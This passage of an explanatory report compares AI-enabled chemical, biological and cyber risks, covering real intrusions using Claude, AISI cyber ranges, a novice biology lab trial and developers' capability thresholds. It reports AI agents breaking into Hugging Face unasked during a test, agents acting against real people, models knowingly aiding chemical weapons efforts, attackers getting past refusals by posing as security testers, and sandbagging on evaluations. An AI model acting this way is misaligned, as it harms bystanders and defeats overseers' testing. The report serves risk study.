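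This second answer works less well for chemical weapons. Aum Shinrikyo needed a great deal of money and a staff of scientists to kill 14 people in Tokyo, so a novice who could do the same with a chatbot would be a new kind of threat.

Neither answer deals with the complaint about substitute tests. Someone who agrees that biology deserves the most attention may still want to know what a model can do in chemistry. Under OpenAI's arrangement, the biological result triggers the safeguards for both fields, which is safe if models become dangerous in biology first or in both at once. The biological tests would give no warning if a model became dangerous in chemistry first.

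There are small signs that the two threats can differ. Two of the three chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 rated its help above the median score from the biology experts, while the third gave it zero. Three people are too few to settle the matter, but their disagreement is a reason to ask more chemists. Evidence of chemical misuse also comes from outside the weapons tests. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic found in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly given small amounts of support to chemical weapons efforts in tests where the models operated a computer.

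## What makes cyber misuse a different kind of threat?

A novice with perfect instructions for a biological or chemical weapon would still have to make it, which takes manual laboratory skill that many beginners lack. A cyberattack takes place in software and requires no such skill, so an AI agent can carry it out instead of only giving advice. The agent can examine a network, write a program that exploits a weakness, run it, read the error message and try again.

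Software is also easy to copy. A criminal whose agent can attack one company can run fifty copies against fifty companies and pay only for the extra computing. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success (an invented figure), a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of fifty succeeds is about 64 per cent:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and a defence that stops one copy may stop them all, so the true chance could be much lower. But a hacker can learn from a failed attempt and try again the same day, while Aum Shinrikyo's biologists spent years on their failed attempts.

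Criminals attempt far more cyberattacks in a day than there have been biological attacks in history. They already have a motive, so AI can increase the threat just by making attacks more profitable. Suppose an attack on a small firm costs $2,000 in labour, and one attack in a hundred brings in $50,000 (the figures are invented). The average attack brings in $500, which is less than it costs, so nobody bothers. If AI cuts the labour cost to $100, the average attack makes a $400 profit, even though the chance of success and the payoff are the same. Anthropic expects this effect to make previously marginal targets worth attacking.

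Most of the harm from cyber misuse is financial and partly reversible, though victims can't make stolen medical records secret again. Attacks on hospitals can also kill patients. In June 2024 criminals used ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, against a company that ran blood tests for several London hospitals. One of the hospital trusts later confirmed that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated in 2023 that, from 2016 to 2021, ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people.

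### Where automation changes an intrusion

An intruder usually studies the target and prepares tools, breaks in, moves from the first computer to more valuable ones, and then steals or damages something. AI helps with some of these steps more than others.

Attackers use AI most for preparation. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67 per cent had used Claude to develop malware (malicious software). At this stage AI replaces skill, because a person who can't program can describe what a tool should do, and it replaces labour by saving experts time. In one intrusion that the industrial security company Dragos examined in *AI in the Breach*, AI cut the work of building tools from days or weeks to hours.

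Speed matters most when attackers are trying to get in. A patch repairs a flaw in a program but also alerts attackers to it, which exposes anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google has found an operation that turned new patches into working attacks and launched them with no human involved, which Google had never seen before. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) puts the time between patch and attack at hours. These attackers exploit familiar kinds of flaws and stolen passwords, but defenders have less time to respond. Automation also produces many attack programs that don't work. Hundreds appeared online after the makers of a widely used programming language repaired two flaws in October 2026, and defenders had to check each one.

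Moving through a network takes more judgement, because every network is different and the intruder has to work out what is valuable. Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5 per cent) had used Claude for this, but they had the highest average scores on Guru and colleagues' risk scale. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that use is shifting towards these later phases. Between the first and second halves of the year, the use of AI to find accounts inside a breached network rose 8.9 per cent, while its use for phishing (tricking people into handing over access) fell 8.6 per cent. The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent, although Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the rise.

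AI saves intruders labour after they reach the data. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which Claude spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting its contents by intelligence value, and the human operator spent five to twenty minutes checking the results. Spies and thieves often steal more than they have time to read, so faster sorting makes large thefts more useful to them.

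People still mostly choose the targets and handle the money, which may limit how much the number of attacks can grow. An extortionist who needs eight days to negotiate with each victim and deals with one at a time would handle about 45 a year, however many networks his agents break into. He could get around this limit by negotiating with several victims at once, selling the data or using a model to negotiate.

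### Criminals, skilled groups and states

Most criminals want money and will take it from anyone, so they look for large numbers of easy victims. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal with only basic coding skills was selling ransomware written by AI. In November 2026, the FBI warned about a free AI hacking tool that, according to ETV Bharat, lets people with minimal expertise attack many targets at once. AI lets these criminals make more attempts and gives beginners a better chance of success, but the harm from each successful attack may stay much the same.

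State hackers and the more capable criminal groups choose victims for their secrets or importance and will spend months on each one. They already have skilled staff, so AI mainly increases the amount of skilled work they can do. According to Google, groups linked to China and North Korea are particularly interested in using AI to find new software flaws. Google's analysts, quoted by Help Net Security, say that the AI attack tools now in use "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. This is a bigger problem for spies, who may hope to stay hidden for a year, than for thieves who will be gone in three hours.

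Researchers disagree about whether AI is closing the gap between unskilled and skilled attackers. Anthropic argues that intent now distinguishes attackers more than sophistication does. Its study of banned accounts found that the least skilled users had used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. But these counts don't show how well anyone used the techniques. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a report by the networking company Cisco's security research group, Talos, concludes that how much AI helps attackers depends largely on their own skill. Unskilled users got programs that technically worked but couldn't improve or update them, while experts built highly effective systems for breaking in.

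Both findings can be true, because the skill an attacker needs depends on the victim. A mediocre program may be enough against a company that hasn't fixed an old flaw, but a well-defended ministry is harder to attack, and expert knowledge still matters there. Nicholas Butts, who directs AI and cybersecurity policy at Microsoft, says in NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* that AI is still not a better hacker than the best humans.

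### What attackers have done so far

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its account in November. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-backed group that had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The operators persuaded Claude to help by claiming that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. The operators picked the targets and gave approval before Claude attacked a weakness, used stolen passwords or took data out.

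Claude's errors slowed the campaign. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its output. Independent researchers disputed Anthropic's account of the campaign because it contained none of the technical traces that would let others confirm an attack, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026).

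The evidence is better for a series of thefts from the Mexican government. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single operator broke into nine government agencies, and investigators later recovered many of the attack files. The security company Gambit Security found that the operator had told Claude in Spanish to act as an elite hacker. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the stolen data included tax and voter information. *AI-Driven Cyberattack Targets Mexican Government Data* (2026), from the less reliable news aggregator ThreatCluster, puts the total at 150 gigabytes, with 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so that figure can't be a count of individual taxpayers. ThreatCluster also reports that Mexican authorities denied any confirmed breach.

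The hacker also got into the office network of a water utility in Monterrey. According to Dragos, Claude identified a system connected to the utility's industrial controls, classified it as a valuable target and looked for a way in. The hacker had shown no earlier interest in such equipment and apparently didn't know what it was for. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the hacker reached the controls. It also saw no new ability to attack industrial systems.

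In September 2026 Anthropic described five more groups that had used Claude for hacking over the previous months.

| Group | Scale | What people did and what AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, probably working for the state | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | People chose each target; agents rebuilt the malware whenever security software detected it |
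| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Data on about 200 customers of one software company; access to more than 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours | People set general goals; in this theft AI did nearly all the work |
| Chinese-speaking spies, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Agents searched for software flaws around the clock; people joined in once there was a way into a network |
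| A Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | The criminal set the targets; agents carried out some attacks unsupervised |
| A French-speaking political activist | 42 targets, at least 14 of them breached | One person directed a team of agents |

A person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so the share of the work that a model does is a poor guide to the danger. It is more useful for estimating how many victims one person can attack. One activist built a search engine that let anyone search by name for people connected to a political movement, a job that would once have needed a team.

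Some of these attackers didn't pay for their AI. The activist ran his campaign for a month on access stolen from Anthropic's customers, which also made his activity look like theirs. Help Net Security reports that such thieves have run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day at a victim's expense.

Like the biological cases in the same report, these cases are a selection, and Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. None of the hacking involved its strongest models. NDTV reports a similar operation that used 44 agents to probe at least 19 organisations, most of them in Japan, in October 2026. Switzerland has also confirmed five attacks with AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, though such a breach doesn't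 necessarily interrupt service.

The public database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or probably did. AI assisted a human in 197 of them, worked with partial independence in 67, and ran the attack on its own in 25. The count rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. Some of the increase may reflect greater interest in the subject, because the database counts only attacks that someone has published a report about. Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the attacks.

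### NotPetya and the question of scale

These intrusions harmed a limited number of organisations. NotPetya, which predates today's chatbots, did much more damage with a single piece of code. On 27 June 2017 hackers from Russian military intelligence released it through an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. It looked like ransomware, but victims couldn't recover their files by paying. The program spread between computers by itself and soon reached international companies with offices in Ukraine.

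NotPetya forced Maersk, the Danish shipping company, to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. It also hit the American drug company Merck and a European subsidiary of FedEx, and it spread back to Russia, where it struck the state oil company Rosneft. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

The most dangerous property of a contagious disease is that the harm doesn't depend on how much the attacker makes, and self-spreading code shares it. Code can also spread much faster, because it doesn't need people to meet. But computers are easier to protect than people once an outbreak has begun. Their owners can disconnect them, wipe them and restore the data, and Maersk rebuilt most of its network in about ten days.

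Even NotPetya did far less harm than the COVID-19 pandemic. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that the pandemic would cost the world economy $12.5 trillion by the end of 2024, 1,250 times the cost of NotPetya. The World Health Organization attributes about 15 million deaths to the pandemic's first two years. NotPetya disrupted some hospitals, but nobody has linked it to deaths on anything like that scale.

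To kill millions of people, a cyberattack would probably have to shut down essential services over a wide area for a long time. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it by hand within hours. A winter storm caused a longer blackout in Texas in February 2021. More than four million homes and businesses lost power, many of them for days, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm. A million deaths would take about 4,000 disasters of that size, or one in which damaged equipment kept water, heating and food supplies from returning for months.

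AI could weaken some of the protections that have kept attacks below that level. Malware written for one system often fails on another, but a model could adapt it to each victim. The Russian-speaking spies in Anthropic's report had already automated part of this, using agents to change the malware until security software no longer recognised it. The same approach might work against many different power companies at once, but nobody has demonstrated it. The failed attempt in Monterrey suggests that industrial controls are still a serious obstacle. Attackers also have reasons to hold back, since criminals have little to gain from destroying the economy they live off, and a state that blacked out another country would risk a war.

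A cyberattack with the economic cost of a pandemic is therefore easier to imagine than one that kills as many people. Neither has happened. The economic damage would require something like NotPetya on a much larger scale, while that many deaths would depend on physical damage or a breakdown of services that people can't repair in time.

### When the attacker may be the model

A model with good hacking skills and an internet connection could attack a computer without human help, whether or not a criminal had told it to. To use a biological weapon, it would need someone to do the laboratory work.

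Even when a person starts the attack, it can be hard to say who made the decisions. ShinyHunters affiliates gave Claude general goals, such as getting data from a broad set of targets, and often didn't understand the networks it was working in. In Monterrey, the hacker chose to break into the utility, but Claude picked out the industrial system. Both cases are misuse because a person meant to do harm, even though Claude chose part of what to attack.

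A person with no criminal purpose can also cause an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, although nobody had told them to attack it.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) drew a general lesson from the incident, warning that deception, unauthorised access and other unintended behaviour will create increasingly serious risk as models get better at cyberattacks. The danger also begins before release, because a model can attack from the computers its developer uses to train and test it.

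How a company should respond still depends on the cause of the attack. It can ban a criminal's account, but there is no one to ban when its own agents attack during a test. In that case, it has to limit what the agents can reach, monitor what they do and be able to stop them. Those measures also help against criminals who misuse the company's service, but not against someone who runs a model on their own computers.

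Attackers may also lose control of what they start. NotPetya's creators presumably didn't want to hit the Russian oil company Rosneft, but their code had no way to distinguish Russian companies from Ukrainian ones. An AI agent might do so, but it might also choose a target its user never had in mind. A criminal who gives an agent a vague goal and leaves it running for days may be unable to predict what it will attack, or to stop it in time.

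## What can tests show about a model's danger in each domain?

Researchers can rehearse a whole attack only in cyber. Biological tests consist of question sets, planning exercises and laboratory trials with harmless stand-ins, and public tests in chemistry are mostly limited to questions. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of danger in cyber than in the other two domains.

### Rehearsing an intrusion

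The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, runs two kinds of cyber test. One kind consists of narrow tasks that each check a single skill, such as finding a weakness in a small, self-contained system and exploiting it to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time.

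Real intruders have to link many such skills, and AISI tests whether models can do this on cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks). Its best-known range, The Last Ones, is the simulated corporate network with the 32-step attack mentioned earlier. It has about 20 computers across four connected networks, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to take it over. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test the initial break-in.

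Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of it (a version saved later in training) and published the result, along with one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The last column of the table shows the range of true success rates compatible with each result, using a standard 95 per cent interval.

| Model | Complete attacks | Compatible true rates |
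|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, according to AISI | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, according to Anterola and colleagues | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% |

The intervals are wide because there were only ten runs. A model that finishes the range 3 per cent of the time would complete two or more runs in about one of every thirty sets of ten, and a model that finishes it 56 per cent of the time would complete two or fewer in about one of every forty. Two completions are unlikely at either rate but quite possible at any rate in between, so it matters little whether GPT-5.5 finished two runs or three.

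The results for the two versions of Mythos Preview may also differ by chance. If both finished 45 per cent of the time, they would still differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of comparisons. The same is true of the gap between the newer checkpoint and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, some of whom pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on various cyber tests. Ten runs each on one range are too few to show which model is better.

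The number of steps completed is more informative than the number of full attacks, because it also measures partial progress in failed runs. Opus 4.6 completed no full attacks but averaged 16 of the 32 steps, and the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. The zero score for full attacks alone would have given no warning of what the next model could do.

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an organisation with industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network, so its ability to attack industrial controls was never tested. The newer checkpoint completed the range in three of ten attempts. That makes the failed attack on the Monterrey water utility a little less reassuring, although the range had no defenders.

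### The computing budget

A range result depends on both the model and how much computing the testers allow. AISI measures this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and allows up to 100 million of them in each run on The Last Ones. Recent models were still making progress when they reached that limit, so a model that fails at 10 million tokens may have failed only because it ran out of tokens.

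GPT-5.5 scored higher on AISI's narrow tasks when it could use more tokens. AISI usually caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep scores comparable over the years. It estimates that six of the tasks would each take a human expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of these on every attempt under the cap, and without the cap it also solved the sixth every time.

An attacker can buy more tokens too, and they are cheap compared with expert labour. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85. If another model cost the same and finished three runs in ten, each completed attack would cost about $280 on average. An unreliable model can therefore still be useful to a criminal if the only consequence of failure is the lost fee. In a real network, however, a failed attempt may alert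 the victim.

The same study tested models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2, the strongest of them in June 2026, got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. It was about four months behind closed models on the narrow tasks. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks, and because a model may stall on a range either from lacking a hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan.

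### A better-defended network

The Last Ones range contains deliberate weaknesses and has no active defenders, and it doesn't penalize a model for setting off an alarm. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them. AISI also began building harder ranges.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from the hardest of a set of cybersecurity simulations. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company has separate networks for office work, management and research, and runs automatic security software. The designers did not deliberately build in a way to break through. The model had to gain control of the research network without a password or any hint about how to proceed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest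 cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven that it completed, and a technical fault cut another short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate above about 74 per cent, and eleven out of eleven imply one above about 72 per cent, so luck can't explain these results. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, which no model had done on its earlier ranges.

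Consistent results can still come from an unrealistic test. A setup mistake in AISI's simulated network let the models make their connections look internal, so they reached protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had switched off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network had no staff watching for intruders, no cloud services and no real users. AISI also tested the models without their cyber safeguards, which a criminal using the public version would have to get round.

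Some of these differences made the range easier than a real network, but others may have made it harder. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also says the test gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

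Other tests cover some of what Zero Energy leaves out. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, reports that models left warning signs when the target had defences, and that their results varied widely between runs. It was published in June, before the Astra models, which may be stealthier. The security company Irregular, which uses real systems instead of simulated ones, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38 per cent), compared with 34 (15 per cent) for GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports AISI's finding of a large jump between the two models, but it also shows that a model with a perfect record on one hard network can still fail most challenges elsewhere.

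Realistic tests can do harm. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI reports that it gave agents internet access during a cyber test because real attackers have it, and that in a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of them in the autumn with tighter controls. It ran Zero Energy without internet access, which kept the test contained but removed resources that an attacker would have.

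None of these tests measures how much harm criminals will do with a model. Anterola and colleagues call The Last Ones the best public proxy for a model's ability to carry out a long attack by itself, but not a direct estimate of success in real cybercrime. A cyber range shows roughly how much the model adds to P, the chance that an attempt succeeds. It doesn't measure how many people will try or how much each success will harm the victim.

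### The laboratory trial

Biology's closest equivalent to a cyber range is a trial in which people do laboratory work with and without AI. Before 2026, most public studies tested only planning or information-gathering, and the few hands-on ones were short or had at most ten participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger hands-on trial, the 153-novice trial that Transformer reported.

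Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and another 76 to use the internet alone. Most of the participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques. The companies' safety filters were off, so they can't explain a poor result.

Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together represented the laboratory part of making a virus but used harmless materials. The researchers gave them goals without instructions and had them pick what they needed from a list that also contained irrelevant items. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

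The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but no difference was large enough to rule out chance. On the task with the biggest gap, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group.

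The trial produced only nine successes in total, too few to show much. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the work proved far harder. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. By the standard sample-size formula, a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would require about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as they had.

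Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all is 85.5 per cent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

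AI users also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. This is a reason not to conclude from the main result that AI had no effect, just as Opus 4.6's 16 steps were a reason not to read too much into its zero. With more time, a novice might have finished the task. But the AI group may also have completed the easy steps faster and then met an obstacle that AI couldn't remove.

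The statistical model estimates that AI improved results on the three core tasks together by a factor of 1.32, with an upper limit of 2.35. In the invented attack chain from earlier, one attempt in 2,000 succeeds without AI. If AI helped only with the laboratory stage, and by the same factor, about one attempt in 1,500 would succeed, or one in 850 at the upper limit. The invented example assumed that coaching makes laboratory success five times as likely, which is well above the improvement these novices got from these models.

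The trial covers only one barrier. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to get materials from suppliers, join the tasks into one continuous project, deliver anything or hide what they were doing. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance, and they say that funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

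### Why do models score so well on questions?

Models look much more dangerous on expert-level tests than they did in the laboratory. OpenAI's o3, for example, beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The novices in Hong and colleagues' study could use o3, among other models, and still mostly failed.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the wording of the tests is part of the reason. Experts write the questions in technical language and include important details that a novice might leave out. The tests are therefore a better guide to how much a model could help a trained scientist than to how much it could help a novice.

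The participants' experience fits this explanation. Those using AI became less convinced that the models were helping between the second week and the eighth, while those without it became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how a movement should look. On one task, the models often gave wrong details, and AI users asked for materials sooner but were no more likely than the other group to choose the right ones.

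Lack of practice with AI may be another reason. Each participant had four hours of training in how to use the models, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. But people who used the models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this.

Question sets are still useful despite this gap because they are cheap, quick and easy to repeat with every new model. The trial took eight weeks of laboratory work, and its results appeared six months after the last session. A model that did badly on the questions would be little help to a novice in the laboratory, but a good score is much harder to interpret.

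### What the chemical tests cover

Chemistry has no equivalent of a cyber range and no published laboratory trial on the scale of Hong and colleagues'. As an example of public testing, Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports a July 2025 assessment of 18 models from American, Chinese and French developers. It tested hazardous knowledge in both biology and chemistry, but tested the ability to find mistakes in laboratory procedures only in biology.

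The lack of a troubleshooting test for chemistry matters because such a test comes closer to practical work than questions about hazardous chemicals do. A chemical attacker's main difficulties are making enough of the agent and delivering it, as Aum Shinrikyo's history shows, and those questions cover neither. A model's score on them could therefore greatly overstate or understate how well it would help someone find out why production had failed.

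The chemical test also records how often a model refuses to answer. This is useful, but it doesn't measure whether the model could answer correctly. Bypassing a model's refusals makes it dangerous only if it can, and a low score that combines refusals with wrong answers doesn't show whether it can.

The Shanghai laboratory sorts models into three zones. Green-zone models need only routine monitoring, yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards, and developers should suspend development or release of red-zone models. No model reached the red zone. For biological and chemical risks together, the laboratory was "unable to rule out" that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, and said a firmer answer would need detailed threat models and deeper testing. Because it gave one verdict for both fields, the result shows little about chemical risk alone.

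Researchers could improve chemical tests by giving novices harmless reactions about as difficult as the dangerous ones, much as Hong and colleagues did with biology tasks, and comparing those who have AI with those who don't. That would test Danzig's claim that a trained chemist can simply follow the recipe. If he is right, AI might help chemists in the laboratory more than it helped the novices in biology, and the biological trial would understate the chemical danger.

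### "Cannot rule out"

The Shanghai laboratory's wording follows from what these tests can show. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it fails at something an attacker would need. Once the model passes, the developer can no longer make that argument, but the result doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because the test covered only part of an attack.

Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, that every dangerous model passes a certain test, and that only 5 per cent of harmless ones do (the numbers are invented). A model that passes then has a 69 per cent chance of being dangerous:

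0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69

A few years later, models have improved so much that 95 per cent of the harmless ones pass as well. A model that passes now has only a 10.5 per cent chance of being dangerous, barely more than before the test. Failing would still rule out danger, but almost no model fails any more. Researchers call such a test saturated.

Cyber tests saturate too. AISI estimates the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI could no longer tell how much longer a task the model could complete. Without the cap on tokens, AISI could not calculate the length at all.

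When models solve a cyber test, evaluators can build a harder one, but it may not stay hard for long. Experts took five months to design, build and secure the Zero Energy range, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, said that he and his colleagues had "expected this range to remain a challenge for much longer". AISI can still make the next version harder by isolating the networks better or adding defenders. In biology, the step after question sets is a laboratory trial, which costs far more and takes months.

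Failing a test shows that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if the model did its best. Shanghai AI Laboratory also tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on an evaluation to hide what it can do. It put certain reasoning models in the yellow zone for scheming and deception, the category that includes sandbagging. Even a test that isn't saturated could miss a dangerous capability if the model sandbags.

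### How long a reassuring result lasts

Hong and colleagues' trial is the best public evidence that AI gives novices only limited help in the laboratory, but it covers only models available in mid-2025. Two new models came out during the trial, and participants got access to both. The newer trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* tested only planning, so it can't update that evidence.

Cyber test results have gone out of date within months, as new models succeeded where earlier ones had failed. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory found that none of the 18 models it tested had crossed even the early-warning line for cyber offence. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never finished The Last Ones, but Mythos Preview finished it in April. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, but the next two models to attempt it succeeded in every completed run.

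Biology may not change as fast, because a novice still has to carry out the model's advice by hand. Better models could remove some of what held the participants back, such as the wrong details on one task, but they may not prevent clumsiness and contamination.

An older trial is still a useful comparison because it shows how rarely novices succeed without AI. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both forecasts were too high, and the one for the AI group was about five times the actual figure. Because so few participants succeeded, a repeat of the experiment with newer models would need more people, more time or easier tasks.

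Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants were beginners with ordinary chat access, not trained scientists or people with AI agents that run biological software for them. The interval of 0.74 to 2.62 also describes only the average effect among beginners. Among a thousand people, a few with unusual talent or patience might gain much more, and a trial with 77 AI users could easily include none of them.

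## Where do AI developers draw the line in each domain?

Test results affect what a company does mainly through its capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it says a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set their own. The table compares OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as of July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, the version that Anterola and colleagues used in their July 2026 comparison. None of the three has a separate threshold for chemical weapons.

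| Domain | Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model must add | Harm the developer has in mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | More likely and more frequent attacks by non-state groups |
| Biological and chemical | OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering itself through connected equipment | Possibly millions of deaths |
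| Biological and chemical | Anthropic, CB-1 (known weapons) | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in getting and using a weapon | Serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Biological and chemical | Anthropic, CB-2 (new weapons) | A well-funded team with trained scientists | Takes the place of a world-leading specialist | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
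| All CBRN weapons | Google DeepMind | Groups with low to medium resources | Uplift in set scenarios | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyber | OpenAI, High | Not specified | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Many more attacks of the existing kinds |
| Cyber | OpenAI, Critical | Not specified | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | A catastrophe caused by a single attacker |
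| Cyber | Anthropic | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| Cyber | Google DeepMind | Not specified | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 threshold both concern models that help novices create known weapons, but Anthropic's also requires that the model help them use the weapon. A model that coached people well through the laboratory stage but was useless for delivery could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Anthropic's.

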